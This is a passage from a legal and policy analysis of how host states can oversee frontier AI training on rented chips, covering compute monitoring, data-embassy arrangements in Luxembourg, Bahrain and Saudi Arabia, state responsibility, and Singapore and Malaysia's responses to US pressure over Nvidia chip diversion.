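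An operator can learn even less about a model's particular skills from power use and network traffic. A model that could help design a pathogen may be the same size as one that writes good poetry and take the same time to train. The training data might offer a clue, and Biden's 2023 executive order had separate reporting rules for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But an operator can't verify what data a tenant used without looking at it. Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable to inspect customers' code and data directly, because cloud providers promise not to look unless they must to keep the system running or obey the law.

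Confidential computing may eventually let a tenant prove facts about its model without revealing the weights. Some chips, including the H100, can run code in a protected area that the operator can't read and produce a signed statement about what ran there. A tenant might use such a statement to prove that it had put its model through a particular safety test and what score it got. In 2024 these methods had not been fully tested in commercial use, and proofs about training were less developed than proofs about finished models. Somebody other than the tenant would also have to choose the test, because the tenant could choose an easy one.

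A host state that relies on operators for information will probably not discover that a model could help its users make biological weapons. It would have to learn this from the tenant, the tenant's home government or a foreign intelligence service. With a list of large tenants, the host state would at least know whom to ask.

### Privacy and trade secrets

The cloud industry objected strongly to the 2024 proposal. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department that it had "grave concerns" about the effects on companies and on users who value the privacy of personal and commercial information. Heim and colleagues report that a US advisory committee had criticized the plan to identify all foreign customers, saying it would be ineffective against cyberattacks, harm privacy and make American cloud companies less competitive.

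These objections are good ones against a rule that covers everyone who rents a server, but much weaker against a rule for tenants with thousands of chips, who are few and nearly always companies. Heim and colleagues would limit oversight to frontier AI and let providers keep the detailed records, releasing them only for enforcement or legal proceedings. Operators already have to know whom to bill and for how many chips, so the main intrusion would be passing that information to a government.

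Trade secrets are a more serious problem for large tenants. A competitor that knew when Alibaba had started a large training run and how many chips it was using could guess when the next model was coming. Google and Microsoft rent out computers and also develop their own models, so they should limit which of their employees can see such records. A Chinese tenant in Malaysia would also worry that its records might reach the US government. Malaysia could reduce that worry by holding the records itself and answering only specific questions from other governments, though the United States might not trust the answers.

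Rahman and Tajdari argue that their method protects privacy because it never accesses a tenant's code, data or weights. That claim is fair for readings taken once a second, but less convincing for a fast probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's, which took 10 million samples a second. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, and in some cases the text that users had typed.

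A probe that samples less often might leak less information. Gargiulo and Kulp found that keeping only one sample in 256 had little effect on accuracy, because most of the useful signal is at low frequencies. That still leaves about 39,000 samples a second, and they did not test whether an attacker could learn anything from those. A safer design would analyze the signal inside the probe, report only whether the chip was training, and delete the recording.

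## Data embassies and other server sites under foreign law

The case for holding a host state responsible for a dangerous training run rests on the host's exclusive authority over its own territory. A few hosts have begun to give up parts of that authority by agreement, so a host that learns of such a run may already have promised another government not to enter the building. If Saudi Arabia agreed that Chinese law governed a hall of servers near Riyadh, it might then argue that China was responsible for whatever Alibaba trained there.

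A data embassy is a server site in one state that another state's law protects or governs by agreement. The second state is called the guest state. Some arrangements provide only protection or only foreign governing law. Luxembourg promises to keep its police away from Estonia's servers but doesn't put the servers under Estonian law. Bahrain puts customers' data under foreign law but doesn't protect the building.

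Three better-known arrangements look similar to these sites. A diplomatic mission represents its government, and the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects its premises and staff without any special agreement about the building. A free zone has special tax and business rules, but the host state makes them. One example is the Saudi Cloud Computing Zone, whose rules the cabinet approved in December 2025 (Arab News, *Saudi Cabinet approves regulatory frameworks for 4 SEZs*, 2025). A contract can also choose foreign law. If Alibaba and a Malaysian operator agreed that English law governs their lease, a judge would use English law to settle an unpaid bill, but the choice wouldn't bind the Malaysian police.

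### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

In 2007 a wave of cyberattacks knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites, and the government later decided to keep copies of its most important records abroad. Estonia and Luxembourg's *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*, signed in June 2017, has ten short articles. The main provisions are:

- **Entry (Article 3).** The premises are inviolable. Luxembourg can't search them or seize anything in them, and its officials may enter only with the approval of Estonia's representative. The treaty presumes approval in a fire or other emergency that endangers safety and needs immediate action.
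- **Protection (Article 4).** Luxembourg must guard the site against intrusion and damage.
- **Equipment (Article 5).** Estonia's machines are immune from every form of legal process, so a creditor couldn't get a court to seize one.
- **Data (Article 6).** The stored data count as Estonian archives, which are also inviolable. Estonia may encrypt its communications, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict them.
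- **Lawful use (Article 7).** Estonia may not use the premises in ways that conflict with the agreement's purpose or with other rules of international law.
- **Applicable law and disputes (Article 8).** International and EU law govern the agreement, supplemented where applicable by the law of Luxembourg. If negotiation fails, three arbitrators decide.
- **Exit (Article 10).** Either state can end the agreement with 24 months' notice.

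No article of the treaty puts Estonia's server room in Luxembourg under Estonian law. Siim Sikkut, the Estonian government's chief information officer, told Euronews (2019) that under the agreement "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". The treaty doesn't support the claim about territory, and it never mentions Estonian jurisdiction. Estonia controls its data there mainly because Luxembourg has agreed to stay out of the room.

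Luxembourg's government told parliament that Estonia's data center there is not legally an embassy, that the Vienna Convention does not apply to it, and that the treaty with Estonia gives no person immunity (Chambre des Députés, *Projet de loi 7185*, 2017). An Estonian technician who committed a crime in the server room could presumably stand trial in Luxembourg. Legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa instead describes the treaty as assigning diplomatic status to the data center, in an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026).

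The treaty doesn't mention cutting the power. Luxembourg could do that without entering the room, but it has promised to provide the premises "in full working condition", so cutting the power would probably break the agreement.

Monaco opened its own site in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) describes Monaco's agreement with Luxembourg as similar to Estonia's.

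### Bahrain's law on customers' data

Bahrain's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* covers private companies as well as governments. It puts a foreign customer's content under the exclusive jurisdiction of the courts and authorities of the state where the customer is "domiciled, constituted or established". Content includes any "computational results" that the customer gets from the cloud service, which seems to cover the weights of a model trained on that service.

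Under Bahrain's decree, a court in the customer's state can order the cloud provider to preserve a model or hand it over. The provider must send Bahrain's attorney general a copy of the order, and the Bahraini authorities will enforce a final order if the foreign court asks them to. The decree applies only to states and data centers that the Council of Ministers has designated. If the council removes one from the list, the decree continues to apply to it for another 120 days.

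The decree does not mention the building or its electricity. Bahraini officials could therefore use their ordinary powers to enter the site, count the chips or disconnect it, but they would have no authority over the weights. It is less clear whether they could order a training run to stop. A run is an activity rather than content, but the tenant would argue that stopping it determines what results exist.

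The foreign state with jurisdiction may also differ from the tenant's home state. If ByteDance rented machines through a Singapore subsidiary and Bahrain had designated Singapore, Singapore's courts would have authority over the model, not China's.

### Saudi Arabia's three kinds of hub

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law combines the two approaches. The communications regulator, CST (2025), opened the draft for comment in April 2025 and said that one of its three kinds of hub was for governments and the other two were for major AI and cloud companies.

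A private hub would hold a foreign government's data and services for its exclusive use. According to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*, it would operate strictly under the guest state's law. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* quotes a provision for "appropriate immunities and privileges" that would cover staff as well as premises, a broader protection than Estonia received. According to O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, Saudi officials could enter only to deal with critical threats such as a fire or a national emergency.

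In an extended hub, a private operator would serve customers under the guest state's law, and the guest state would have to guarantee that the operator complied with the relevant rules. Al Tamimi's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) notes that the provisions on private hubs would apply to extended hubs too unless the parties agreed otherwise. A company's training cluster might therefore receive protection designed for government records.

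A virtual hub would be much like a designated data center in Bahrain. A cloud provider would run it, and the courts of the customer's state would have exclusive jurisdiction over the customer's content. But Saudi Arabia would keep the right to "take action" if it reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content could be a harmful act against the kingdom "or any other state". Pinsent Masons describe this power only for virtual hubs.

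The Council of Ministers could end any of these arrangements to protect Saudi safety, national security or sovereignty, or if Saudi Arabia no longer had diplomatic relations with the guest state. A virtual hub would then keep its protections for another 120 days, and the other hubs would keep theirs for as long as their agreements with the guest states provided.

Saudi Arabia had not enacted the draft law as of 2026, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. In August of that year, Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* named Bahrain as the only country to have passed a data embassy law.

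### Newer schemes in the Gulf and India

In January 2026 the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 announced a "Digital Embassies" framework for governments that want to run AI before they have data centers of their own. G42 compares sovereignty to a flag "that travels with a workload". Agreements between governments would settle whose law applies, and G42's software would enforce each government's rules on access and data. The announcement mentions talks with partner countries but names no government that has signed. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) presents the plan as part of G42's effort to find customers for its large data centers.

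The same month, India and the UAE agreed to explore digital embassies, according to *India, UAE to Explore 'Digital Embassies' for Sovereign Data Security* (2026). Internet Policy Review reports that Singapore has looked at a site in GIFT City, a financial zone in the Indian state of Gujarat. Drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 increased interest in such schemes, although a treaty with the host state would not have prevented the strikes.

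The review's main criticism is that these sites depend on American chips and software whatever law governs them. An agreement between Saudi Arabia and China wouldn't end either country's dependence on Nvidia or remove any American license requirement for the chips.

### A company's cluster instead of a government's records

Estonia's servers in Luxembourg hold backups that endanger no one else, so other countries lose nothing when Luxembourg promises not to enter the site. But a company's training cluster might produce a model that harms third states, and the same promise would then keep out the only government that can lawfully inspect the cluster.

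The Luxembourg treaty would also need rewriting to cover a company, because it protects equipment that Estonia owns and data that Estonia stores. China could buy the chips and declare the weights to be state archives, but it would then be much harder to argue that the training was Alibaba's private business. The host could instead extend the protection to private property. It is free to limit its own powers this way, but it would be giving a company protection that many courts deny even to foreign governments when they act commercially.

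| | Luxembourg treaty | Bahrain's decree | Saudi private or extended hub (draft) | Saudi virtual hub (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can host officials enter? | With Estonia's approval, presumed in an emergency | Yes, under ordinary Bahraini law | In an emergency, or as the agreement allows | Probably, under ordinary Saudi law |
| Can the host cut the power? | Physically yes, but probably in breach of the treaty | The decree doesn't prevent it | Physically yes, but it must provide the necessary resources | Yes, at least if it reasonably fears harm to another state |
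| Who decides disputes? | Arbitrators, for disputes between the two states | The customer's courts, for content | Depends on the agreement | The customer's courts, for content |
| How long does protection last after the host withdraws? | 24 months | 120 days | As agreed | 120 days |

These notice periods give a government enough time to move its records, but they are too long to stop a training run. A 90-day run could start after the host gave notice and finish before even the shorter period ended. Under the Luxembourg treaty, a tenant could complete eight such runs in a row during the notice period.

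Inviolability bars the host state from inspecting the server room, but the host can still learn something by reading an electricity meter outside the premises and counting servers as they pass through customs. Monitoring network traffic would be riskier, since the Luxembourg treaty protects the confidentiality of communications.

A host could also negotiate better access. The World Economic Forum suggests that a joint commission regularly review technical readings and audit results, and that operators commission AI safety evaluations where appropriate. It also wants guest states to be free to encrypt everything and keep the keys to themselves, so the commission would have to rely on readings that don't reveal the content. In the UAE, G42 already gives American partners continuous information about American chips, according to the UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships* (2026).

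### Whether responsibility follows control

If a guest state takes control of a site, it seems fair for it to take responsibility too. The ICJ supported this view in its 1971 opinion on South Africa's illegal occupation of Namibia, saying that a state's liability for acts affecting other states rests on "physical control of a territory" and not on sovereignty or legal title.

The American naval base at Guantanamo Bay shows which state is held responsible when a foreign state's control of a site is nearly complete. Under a 1903 lease, Cuba keeps "ultimate sovereignty" while the United States exercises "complete jurisdiction and control". After the United States began holding terrorism suspects there in 2002, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights addressed its requests about their treatment to the United States, not Cuba. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that the prisoners could challenge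 their detention in American courts, largely because of that control. Blaming Cuba for their treatment would be unreasonable, since it calls the base illegal and can't send anyone in.

Britain kept sovereignty over its two bases in Cyprus when the country became independent in 1960. Although people often compare them to leased bases, Britain is therefore responsible there as the territorial state. It also declared that year that it would not allow civilian businesses on the bases unless they served military needs, so a cloud company could hardly use them to escape Cypriot law.

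The guest state of a data embassy has much less control over its site than the United States has over Guantanamo. It has no troops guarding the site, and it depends on the host for electricity. Even the United States had to ship in water and build a desalination plant after Cuba cut off Guantanamo's water supply in 1964. A guest state would find it difficult to replace the host's grid in the middle of a large training run.

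A state can also let foreign officials apply their own law on its soil without ceding the territory. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a facility in Abu Dhabi where American customs officers inspect travelers and enforce US law, though the site remains UAE territory.

The guest state therefore becomes responsible for what it controls, but the host remains responsible for the rest. The change could matter a great deal for China. In an ordinary lease, China can argue that regulating Alibaba is different from having jurisdiction over what Alibaba does in another country. It couldn't easily make that argument about an extended hub, because it would have accepted that its law applied there and guaranteed that the operator complied.

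### Whether a host can sign away its duties to others

Under the law of treaties, an agreement between two states can't take away a third state's rights without its consent. If Saudi Arabia owes India a duty to prevent harm from Saudi territory, a hub agreement with China doesn't cancel that duty.

The law on the use of force contains a direct precedent. Under the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, a state commits aggression if it puts its territory at another state's disposal and then allows that state to attack a third state from it, so having lent the territory is no defense. The rule covers only aggression, which is far more serious than anything a training run is likely to involve, but the reasoning is hard to confine to armed attacks.

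A German case about the American air base at Ramstein is closer to rented computing, because the harm happened far away and only data passed through the base. Yemenis whose relatives had died in an American drone strike argued that Germany had to act because a satellite station at Ramstein relayed signals for the drones. In July 2025 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected their complaint. But it accepted that Germany could have a duty to protect people abroad if there was a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious risk that the other state was systematically violating international law. The court was applying the German constitution, so the case doesn't establish what one state owes another.

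Embassies are the best counterexample. In 1984 someone inside the Libyan embassy in London shot and killed a police officer, Yvonne Fletcher. Britain broke off diplomatic relations and let the occupants leave the country rather than storm the building. A host might argue that if international law allows that result after a killing, it must also allow a Chinese hub that Saudi Arabia can't enter.

But nearly every state has joined the Vienna Convention and accepted this cost in return for the protection of its own embassies. India has made no such bargain about a hub near Riyadh. This is why it matters whether a data embassy has diplomatic status, and Luxembourg's view that its Estonian site has none seems the safer one. Two governments shouldn't be able to create a new kind of embassy that everyone else has to respect simply by using the word in an agreement. (Third states may still have to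 leave the site alone for other reasons, such as respect for the host's sovereignty.)

The duty to prevent harm requires a state to use the means available to it, and a host that has promised in a bilateral agreement not to enter a site has fewer lawful means. But the host chose to give them up, and international law doesn't let a state plead force majeure (that events beyond its control made compliance impossible) if its own conduct caused the situation. A host that promised inviolability to a training cluster without keeping any way to respond to a warning would probably have failed in its duty when it signed the agreement.

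### A complaint about a hub near Riyadh

Suppose Saudi Arabia enacts its draft law and agrees with China to set up an extended hub that has the usual protections of a private hub. Alibaba begins a 90-day training run there. On day 30, India identifies the hub to both governments and gives them evidence that the model could help users make biological weapons. Assume that continuing the run without safeguards would violate India's rights.

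India has no right to enter the hub itself, for the same reason that Britain had no right to sweep Albanian waters for mines. Saudi Arabia can identify the operator and the guest state immediately, because the draft law requires a register of hubs. Saudi Arabia asks China to let inspectors in, and China refuses.

Riyadh could try to rely on the emergency exception, which would clearly cover a fire in the server room but less clearly a model that might help someone attack India next year. Ending the agreement would be too slow unless the agreement allowed immediate withdrawal. The Council of Ministers would also need a Saudi reason for ending it, although the risk of a serious dispute with India might count as one.

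Saudi Arabia could instead cut the power on day 35. This would break its promise to supply the hub, but it might be lawful as a countermeasure, a proportionate breach in response to another state's earlier breach. If the agreement required the hub to follow international law, China would have committed that earlier breach by violating an obligation to Saudi Arabia. Countermeasures must respect the inviolability of diplomatic premises and archives, so giving the hub diplomatic status would make it harder for Saudi Arabia to justify also entering by force.

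If Saudi Arabia did nothing and the model later caused harm, both governments could be responsible. China had authority over Alibaba and had guaranteed the operator's compliance. Saudi Arabia had a specific warning and could have cut the power, so its promise to China would be a weak defense against India. If Saudi Arabia had instead pressed China for access and then disconnected the hub, it would have a good defense, even if Alibaba had already copied an unfinished model to Hangzhou.

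The case would be simpler in a virtual hub, because Saudi Arabia would have kept an explicit right to act against harm to "any other state" and wouldn't need China's permission or a theory about countermeasures. It could write the same right into every extended hub agreement. But China might refuse to sign on those terms, and a host competing for data centers would be tempted to leave the right out.

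## What Singapore and Malaysia did under US pressure

The dispute over a Saudi hub is hypothetical, but the United States has pressed Singapore and Malaysia over Nvidia chips for almost two years, and both have made some concessions. Singapore has prosecuted people accused of lying to server suppliers. Malaysia requires permits to send American AI chips out of the country. Both measures address the diversion of hardware. Neither government took a public step against remote rental until November 2026, when the United States already required licenses for much of it.

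### Dell and Supermicro servers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI assistant that alarmed American investors, and US officials began asking whether it had obtained restricted chips through other countries, including Singapore. On February 26 Singapore's police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. Three men were to be charged with fraud the next day, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025), and the police were investigating 22 individuals and companies.

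K Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs minister, said that the American manufacturers Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which then sent them to Malaysia (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). He did not know whether the servers had stayed there. He thought they might contain Nvidia chips covered by US export controls, but did not confirm this.

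Prosecutors told a court in March that the case involved $390 million of transactions, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). That figure covers all the disputed sales, and nobody has shown in court how many of the servers, if any, reached China.

### Why Singapore charged fraud

Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls, so its prosecutors used section 424B of the penal code, which punishes fraud by false representation with up to 20 years in prison. The alleged victims are the suppliers. Chua (2025), in *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*, reports that two of the men allegedly assured Supermicro that the servers would go only to the authorized recipients.

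This charge is easier to prove than a breach of export controls. Prosecutors have to show that someone in Singapore dishonestly told a supplier something false, but not that the chips were on an American control list or that the servers went to China. If a company promised Dell that it would use the servers itself and then passed them to someone else in Malaysia, the promise was false wherever the servers are now.

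Suppliers ask about end users largely to comply with US law, so Singapore can punish some of the lies that help people evade US controls.

But the charge requires a lie, so the fraud law doesn't affect ordinary leasing. An operator that tells Dell it will install the servers in Johor and rent them to a Chinese company has deceived nobody. One of the alleged lies in this case, though, was about leasing. Prosecutors say Li Ming, the Chinese national among the three men, told Supermicro that his company, Luxuriate Your Life, would hold the servers and lease them to other companies.

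Shanmugam also suggested that customs declarations about the servers' final destination might be false, which would mean the companies had deceived Singapore's own agencies. Customs officers opened an investigation under the Customs Act and the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act. None of the charges the police have since described falls under either law.

### More defendants and a house worth S$55 million

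On April 2, 2026, prosecutors charged a fourth person, the chief financial officer of Aperia International. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) alleges that she conspired with the company's chief executive, Alan Wei, and its head of sales to tell Dell that Aperia International would be the servers' end user.

The largest set of charges came in July. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), the alleged conspiracy ran from November 2023 to February 2025 and deceived Dell, Supermicro and the Taiwanese manufacturer Asus. Each of the three Aperia officers now faces eight fraud charges as well as money laundering charges. Three Aperia companies face eight fraud charges between them, and Luxuriate Your Life faces two. These four are the first companies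 Singapore has prosecuted in the investigation. Li faces two fraud charges and three others, including one for running a business for a fraudulent purpose.

The police also barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million (roughly US$43 million) and seized about S$1 million in bank accounts. They allege that Wei paid for the house partly with S$38 million in criminal proceeds.

Wei and the three Aperia companies are contesting all the charges (Alkhatib 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Their lawyers asked the authorities to consider the "regulatory flux" at the time and said the sales had to comply with several countries' rules. That may become a serious argument at trial, since US chip rules changed repeatedly between 2023 and 2025, but those changes wouldn't make a false statement about the end user true. The court scheduled pre-trial conferences for August 14. The Ministry of Home Affairs'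 November 12 summary of the cases mentioned charges against four people and four companies but no convictions.

### Malaysia's permit rule of July 2025

In March 2025 Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, told the Financial Times that Washington wanted his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. On July 4 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was drafting a rule to restrict AI chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand. Ten days later, Malaysia announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of American origin, or shipping them through the country, would need a permit.

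The ministry relied on section 12 of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all for goods not on the act's control list, which did not include these chips. Under section 12, exporters must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping if they know or have reason to suspect that someone will misuse the goods or use them for a restricted activity. The ministry presented this as a way to close the gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

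The catch-all is an awkward basis for the rule because the act defines restricted activities mainly in terms of weapons of mass destruction, and an exporter could argue that chips for a Chinese chatbot company fall outside that definition. In practice, few exporters would get far enough to test the argument, because permit applicants must also produce an American re-export license, which in effect lets the US government decide first.

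The rule covers chips leaving Malaysia, but not chips arriving there or how they are used once installed. A company in Johor with 100 servers would need a permit to ship them to Hong Kong, but it could let an engineer in Hangzhou log in remotely, train a model on them and download it without one.

### A proposed law on monitoring data centers

In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law that would let it monitor data centers, including their use of high-performance chips. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), companies applying to build a data center would have to disclose who would operate it, where it would be and how many graphics processors it would bring in.

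Company declarations would give Malaysia a count of the chips, which would help it find missing ones. If a company had declared 5,000 chips and an inspector found 3,000, someone would have to explain the difference. This would be much better than relying on permit applications, since smugglers are unlikely to apply.

The law would do much less about rental. The disclosures that Johari described identify the operator but not the tenant, and they apply to companies planning to build. Malaysia has approved 117 data centers, of which 55 were operating in November, so it matters a great deal whether the law would cover existing sites. Johari also said that restricted chips should come to Malaysia for domestic use and not for re-export. He didn't say whether it counts as domestic use when Alibaba uses a chip in Johor and all the output leaves Malaysia.

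### The allegations against Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out computing power. Its Malaysian subsidiary is Speedmatrix. C4ADS cites reports by Bloomberg and the New York Times that Megaspeed is Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion of imports by 2025. C4ADS adds that some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

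Megaspeed is suspected of sending restricted chips to China, which would violate US export law, and of renting chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, which was generally lawful before November 2026. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

Two governments have investigated Megaspeed, at first without coordinating. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list.

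Singapore started its own investigation in February 2025, over possible false declarations about servers. It first learned of US interest in Megaspeed on June 24, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). That day, BIS officers inspected the company, and Singapore's police questioned its chief executive and took her passport. So the two governments had investigated the same company separately for about four months. A host state's duty to act is clearest after another state has warned it, but the United States, the supplier state, seems to have withheld its suspicions from Singapore for months.

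The American statement calls the inspection an "enforcement action", whereas Singapore calls it a voluntary check. Singapore's description is more legally accurate, because the officers needed Singapore's consent.

The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and Singapore's police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. To find out, they needed records from abroad, including from Supermicro. The ministry says that Supermicro gave limited cooperation and that Singapore raised this with American officials on July 7, 2025. It says Singapore has repeated the request several times since that September, with little result. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has said much the same in public. The United States may have had good reasons for not providing more help, since it was running its own criminal investigation and such evidence is often confidential. But it is hard for the United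 States to blame Singapore for acting slowly if an American company had the records Singapore needed.

By December 2026 neither government had established that Megaspeed diverted any chips. In February 2026 Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that the former chief executive had committed offenses over the declarations, but concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role in the company. They therefore issued her a stern warning and barred her from returning. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since the investigation began. The American statement, without making an accusation, promises action on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

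### Alibaba's deposit

Megaspeed's reported link to Alibaba is a rental arrangement. *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes Singapore corporate records obtained by Bloomberg. Alibaba set up a Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, in July 2023. Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024, and on June 18 it paid up to nearly $474 million in advance. Megaspeed put up shares in Speedmatrix as collateral and began importing Nvidia chips within a week.

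A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the payment was a deposit for rented computing power. This is plausible because a small cloud company often can't borrow enough to buy chips until it has a customer, so a large tenant pays part of the cost up front. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. If those chips stayed in Johor, the arrangement was much like other leases Chinese companies were openly signing at the time.

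The records are also consistent with the chips having been diverted, because a deposit doesn't show where they ended up. Alibaba says that Apex has "never diverted" restricted chips. Alibaba didn't say whether it rented them, and it had no legal reason to deny doing so.

This helps explain why Johari said on November 12, the day Singapore published its account, that Malaysia had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. If the company had bought the processors for its own data centers, he told reporters, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". He was right as far as rental was concerned, because Malaysia had no law against serving Chinese tenants.

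It was a weaker answer to the smuggling allegation, because the dispute was about whether the chips were still in the data centers. Malaysia could have checked by counting them. Even then, the permit rule might not have helped much. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 and the rule began in July, so any chips that had already left Malaysia by then would not have needed a permit.

### Seven companies on the Entity List

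On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List. They were Megaspeed, Apex and Swiftdata in Singapore, Speedmatrix and MSFusion in Malaysia, Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary, and PT Megaspeed International. Anyone supplying them with goods or technology covered by US export rules now needs a license, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. Bloomberg reported that this may be the first time the US has listed an Alibaba subsidiary.

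Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the stated reason for the listing, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips. The listing is not a finding of guilt, and the rule doesn't name any chips that reached unauthorized users. The rule also seems to mistakenly place PT Megaspeed International, Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, in Malaysia. Malaysian officials say the company isn't there.

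Malaysia responded within a day. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that the trade ministry said the country's investment authority would notify every data center operator of the listing and advise them not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services. This arguably went further than American law required, because the Entity List restricts the supply of goods, software and technology, and renting out floor space and electricity isn't obviously any of those. But the ministry didn't announce a penalty for ignoring the advice.

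Singapore focused more on giving American officials access. On November 17, the day after Washington announced its new rule on chips for Chinese tenants, the prime minister offered to facilitate US checks on how companies in Singapore use advanced chips, as Singapore had already done once, at Megaspeed. On November 24 he went further and said that the two governments were working on a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement" (Wong, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

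If that becomes a standing arrangement, American officers could inspect data centers in Singapore without a new negotiation each time. Singapore could still say that it enforces only its own laws. The governments haven't published any terms, so it's unclear whether the checks would cover tenants and how they use the machines or only confirm that the chips are where they should be.

### What moved the two governments

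The sequence of events is the main evidence that pressure worked.

| Host's action | What had happened shortly before | Effect on lawful rental |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's raids, February 26, 2025 | US officials were asking whether DeepSeek had bought chips through Singapore | None |
| Malaysia's permit rule, July 14, 2025 | Bloomberg reported a draft US rule restricting chip sales to Malaysia | None |
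| Malaysia's proposed monitoring law, November 12, 2026 | News reports about Megaspeed brought new attention to Malaysia | Unclear, since tenants may not be covered |
| Singapore's offer to facilitate checks, November 17, 2026 | Washington announced a license requirement for chips sent to Singapore | Possible, depending on what the checks cover |
| Malaysia's advice to data centers, November 24, 2026 | Washington blacklisted the seven companies | Cuts off those companies |

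Singapore's raids are the weakest example of action under US pressure. Shanmugam said that they followed an anonymous tip, that the United States had made no request, and that the investigation was independent. He had an obvious reason to say so, since governments dislike appearing to take orders. Even without a request, American attention could have made the police take the tip more seriously, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

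Malaysia's change of position on Speedmatrix is the best example. On November 12, the trade minister could see no law under which to investigate the company. Twelve days later, his ministry advised every data center in the country to shut it out. Malaysia had passed no new law in between, and nobody had published proof that Speedmatrix had smuggled anything. The obvious change was that the United States had listed the company. The ministry used advice because the government still had no apparent power to punish Speedmatrix.

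Access to chips seems to have mattered more than any legal argument. According to Mustaffa, data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, across 86 projects. CNA puts the total since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. The 117 approved data centers could use up to 23,500 megawatts. Most of that capacity doesn't exist yet, and much of it will be worth little to investors if operators can't fill it with Nvidia chips.

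Malaysia also stands to lose by complying with US demands. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the new American rules. This is a single estimate from an anonymous source, who said that operators had reserved about half of their planned electricity for Chinese clients. Others in the industry expected less damage because many Malaysian data centers also run social media and shopping services.

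So Malaysia had to choose between losing some Chinese customers and risking access to the chips that all its customers need. The United States was also its largest foreign investor, at about RM60 billion (roughly $15 billion), compared with about RM38 billion each from China and Singapore. Under that pressure, it is less surprising that Malaysia gave up seven companies than that it gave up so little else. Soon afterward, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was still telling parliament that Malaysia would not accept American conditions on companies from China.

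Singapore has more at stake as a trading center for chips than as a host. According to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026), it accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales in 2025, but only about 1% of the chips were used there. If both figures refer to the same total, fewer than one in twenty of the chips billed to Singapore stayed in the country. The prime minister thought Singapore could manage losing some of that trade and was more worried about the chips that companies in Singapore use themselves. Singapore and the United States have since agreed to work on "trusted access" to American technology for users in Singapore, which gives Singapore a direct reason to cooperate on checks.

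Companies may also have reacted to Washington without much prompting from their own governments. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that DayOne, a data center company partly owned by the Chinese firm GDS, decided to drop Speedmatrix after the listing. Faisal's *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that DayOne was the second landlord to leave and that it began contacting its lenders on November 24, the same day as Malaysia's advice. An operator that needs bank loans and a steady supply of Nvidia chips had enough reason to drop a blacklisted tenant anyway, so the advice may have had little effect.

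### How much Chinese training stopped

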